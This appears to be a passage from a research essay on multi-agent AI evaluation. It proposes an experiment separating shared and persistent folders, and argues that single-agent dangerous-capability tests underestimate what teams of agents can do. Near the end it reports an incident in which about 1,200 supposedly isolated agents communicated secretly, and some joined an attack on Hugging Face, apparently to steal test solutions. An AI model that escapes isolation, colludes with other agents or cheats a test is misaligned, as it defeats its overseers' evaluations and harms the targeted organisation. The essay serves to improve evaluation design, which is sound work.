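Comparisons between teams and separate agents usually change two things at once. The team's members see each other's results, and those results also remain for later use. To separate the effects, an experiment could vary both, with the same model, checker and total budget in four arrangements:

1. Agents work in isolation, and a program wipes their folders at the end of each session.
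2. Agents work in isolation, but each one's successor inherits its private folder.
3. Agents share a folder during a session, and the program then wipes it.
4. Agents share a folder that remains for the next session.

Suppose ten agents each have 50 rounds, divided into sessions of ten, and each attempt at a stage has a one in ten chance of success. Each arrangement therefore allows 500 attempts in total. The table shows the expected furthest stage that any agent reaches, calculated with the payroll arithmetic and assuming that checks are perfect and sharing takes no time.

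| | Folders wiped | Folders kept |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in isolation | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Agents sharing | 8.2 | 20 |

Keeping the folders adds five stages when agents work in isolation and nearly twelve when they share. If real agents showed the same pattern, persistence and sharing together would help more than the sum of their separate effects. If instead a shared folder that was wiped did almost as well as one that was kept, most of the benefit would come from agents working together at the same time.

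A fifth arrangement should give one agent the whole budget and a persistent folder. In the payroll example, that agent would almost certainly finish too, but much later. If the same happened on a real task, the folder would explain why the group could finish the task, and the number of agents would explain only how quickly it did so.

The wipe has to remove old versions of the code and any summaries that the harness carries over, since an agent could recover earlier work from them. The budget has to include the tokens that agents spend reading and writing notes, and the final grade should come from a test that no agent can see. Bakker changed the results of 32 agents by changing only who could see whose work, so the experiment should include a sparse network as well as a fully shared folder.

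Earlier experiments cover parts of this design. Karimi and colleagues removed parts of the store while agents worked one after another, and Gao and colleagues removed comments and then the shared record. Neither study tested every combination of sharing and wiping.

The full design would be affordable. At the prices Wang and colleagues used, ten runs of each of the four main arrangements, with ten agents per run, would cost about $7,300 in model computation for one task. Measuring whether persistence and sharing reinforce each other needs more runs, because that estimate combines the random variation of all four arrangements. Making it as precise as the estimate of persistence's average effect takes four times as many runs.

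### What single-agent tests miss

Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, but these tests can underestimate what a model could do in a group. Wang and colleagues raise this concern about their own browser-security task, which scores agents from 0 to 16 by the milestones they reach in an attack.

| Arrangement of Qwen agents | Score |
|---|---|
| One agent, on average | 3.75 |
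| One team of ten, on average | 5.40 |
| Best of 100 agents alone | 6.00 |
| Best of ten teams of ten | 7.00 |

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can reach the sixth milestone. The formula gives about 4.6 for the best of five separate runs, so the model would look comfortably safe, but someone with a hundred agents could reach the sixth.

Some evaluators already correct part of this error by using repeated attempts. CWE-bench gives each agent four attempts, and Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times. These attempts were independent, so they measure coverage but not what agents could build from each other's partial results. The Superminds Test evaluates a whole society of agents instead, although a poor result from one society doesn't show what a better-organised group could do.

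Evaluators can't test every possible group, but they could run a few small teams with a shared store and estimate what a larger number of teams would achieve. In the browser task, a team of ten averages 5.40 with a standard deviation of 0.92, so the formula gives 6.8 for the best of ten teams, close to the measured 7.00. This is only a partial check, because the average and standard deviation come from the same ten teams as the measured best. Evaluators can't substitute single-agent runs for team runs, because single-agent runs don't measure how much sharing raises the average.

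Agents that are tested separately may also not stay isolated. A report by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate through a message board. According to Ananthaswamy, who quotes the report, they sent over 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a test instead of solving it. Evaluators therefore have to check for shared channels and leftover files even if they intend to measure one agent at a time.

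The contents of the store matter as much as the number of agents. A test that always starts with an empty folder doesn't measure what an agent could do with nineteen finished stages to build on, even if it allows many attempts.
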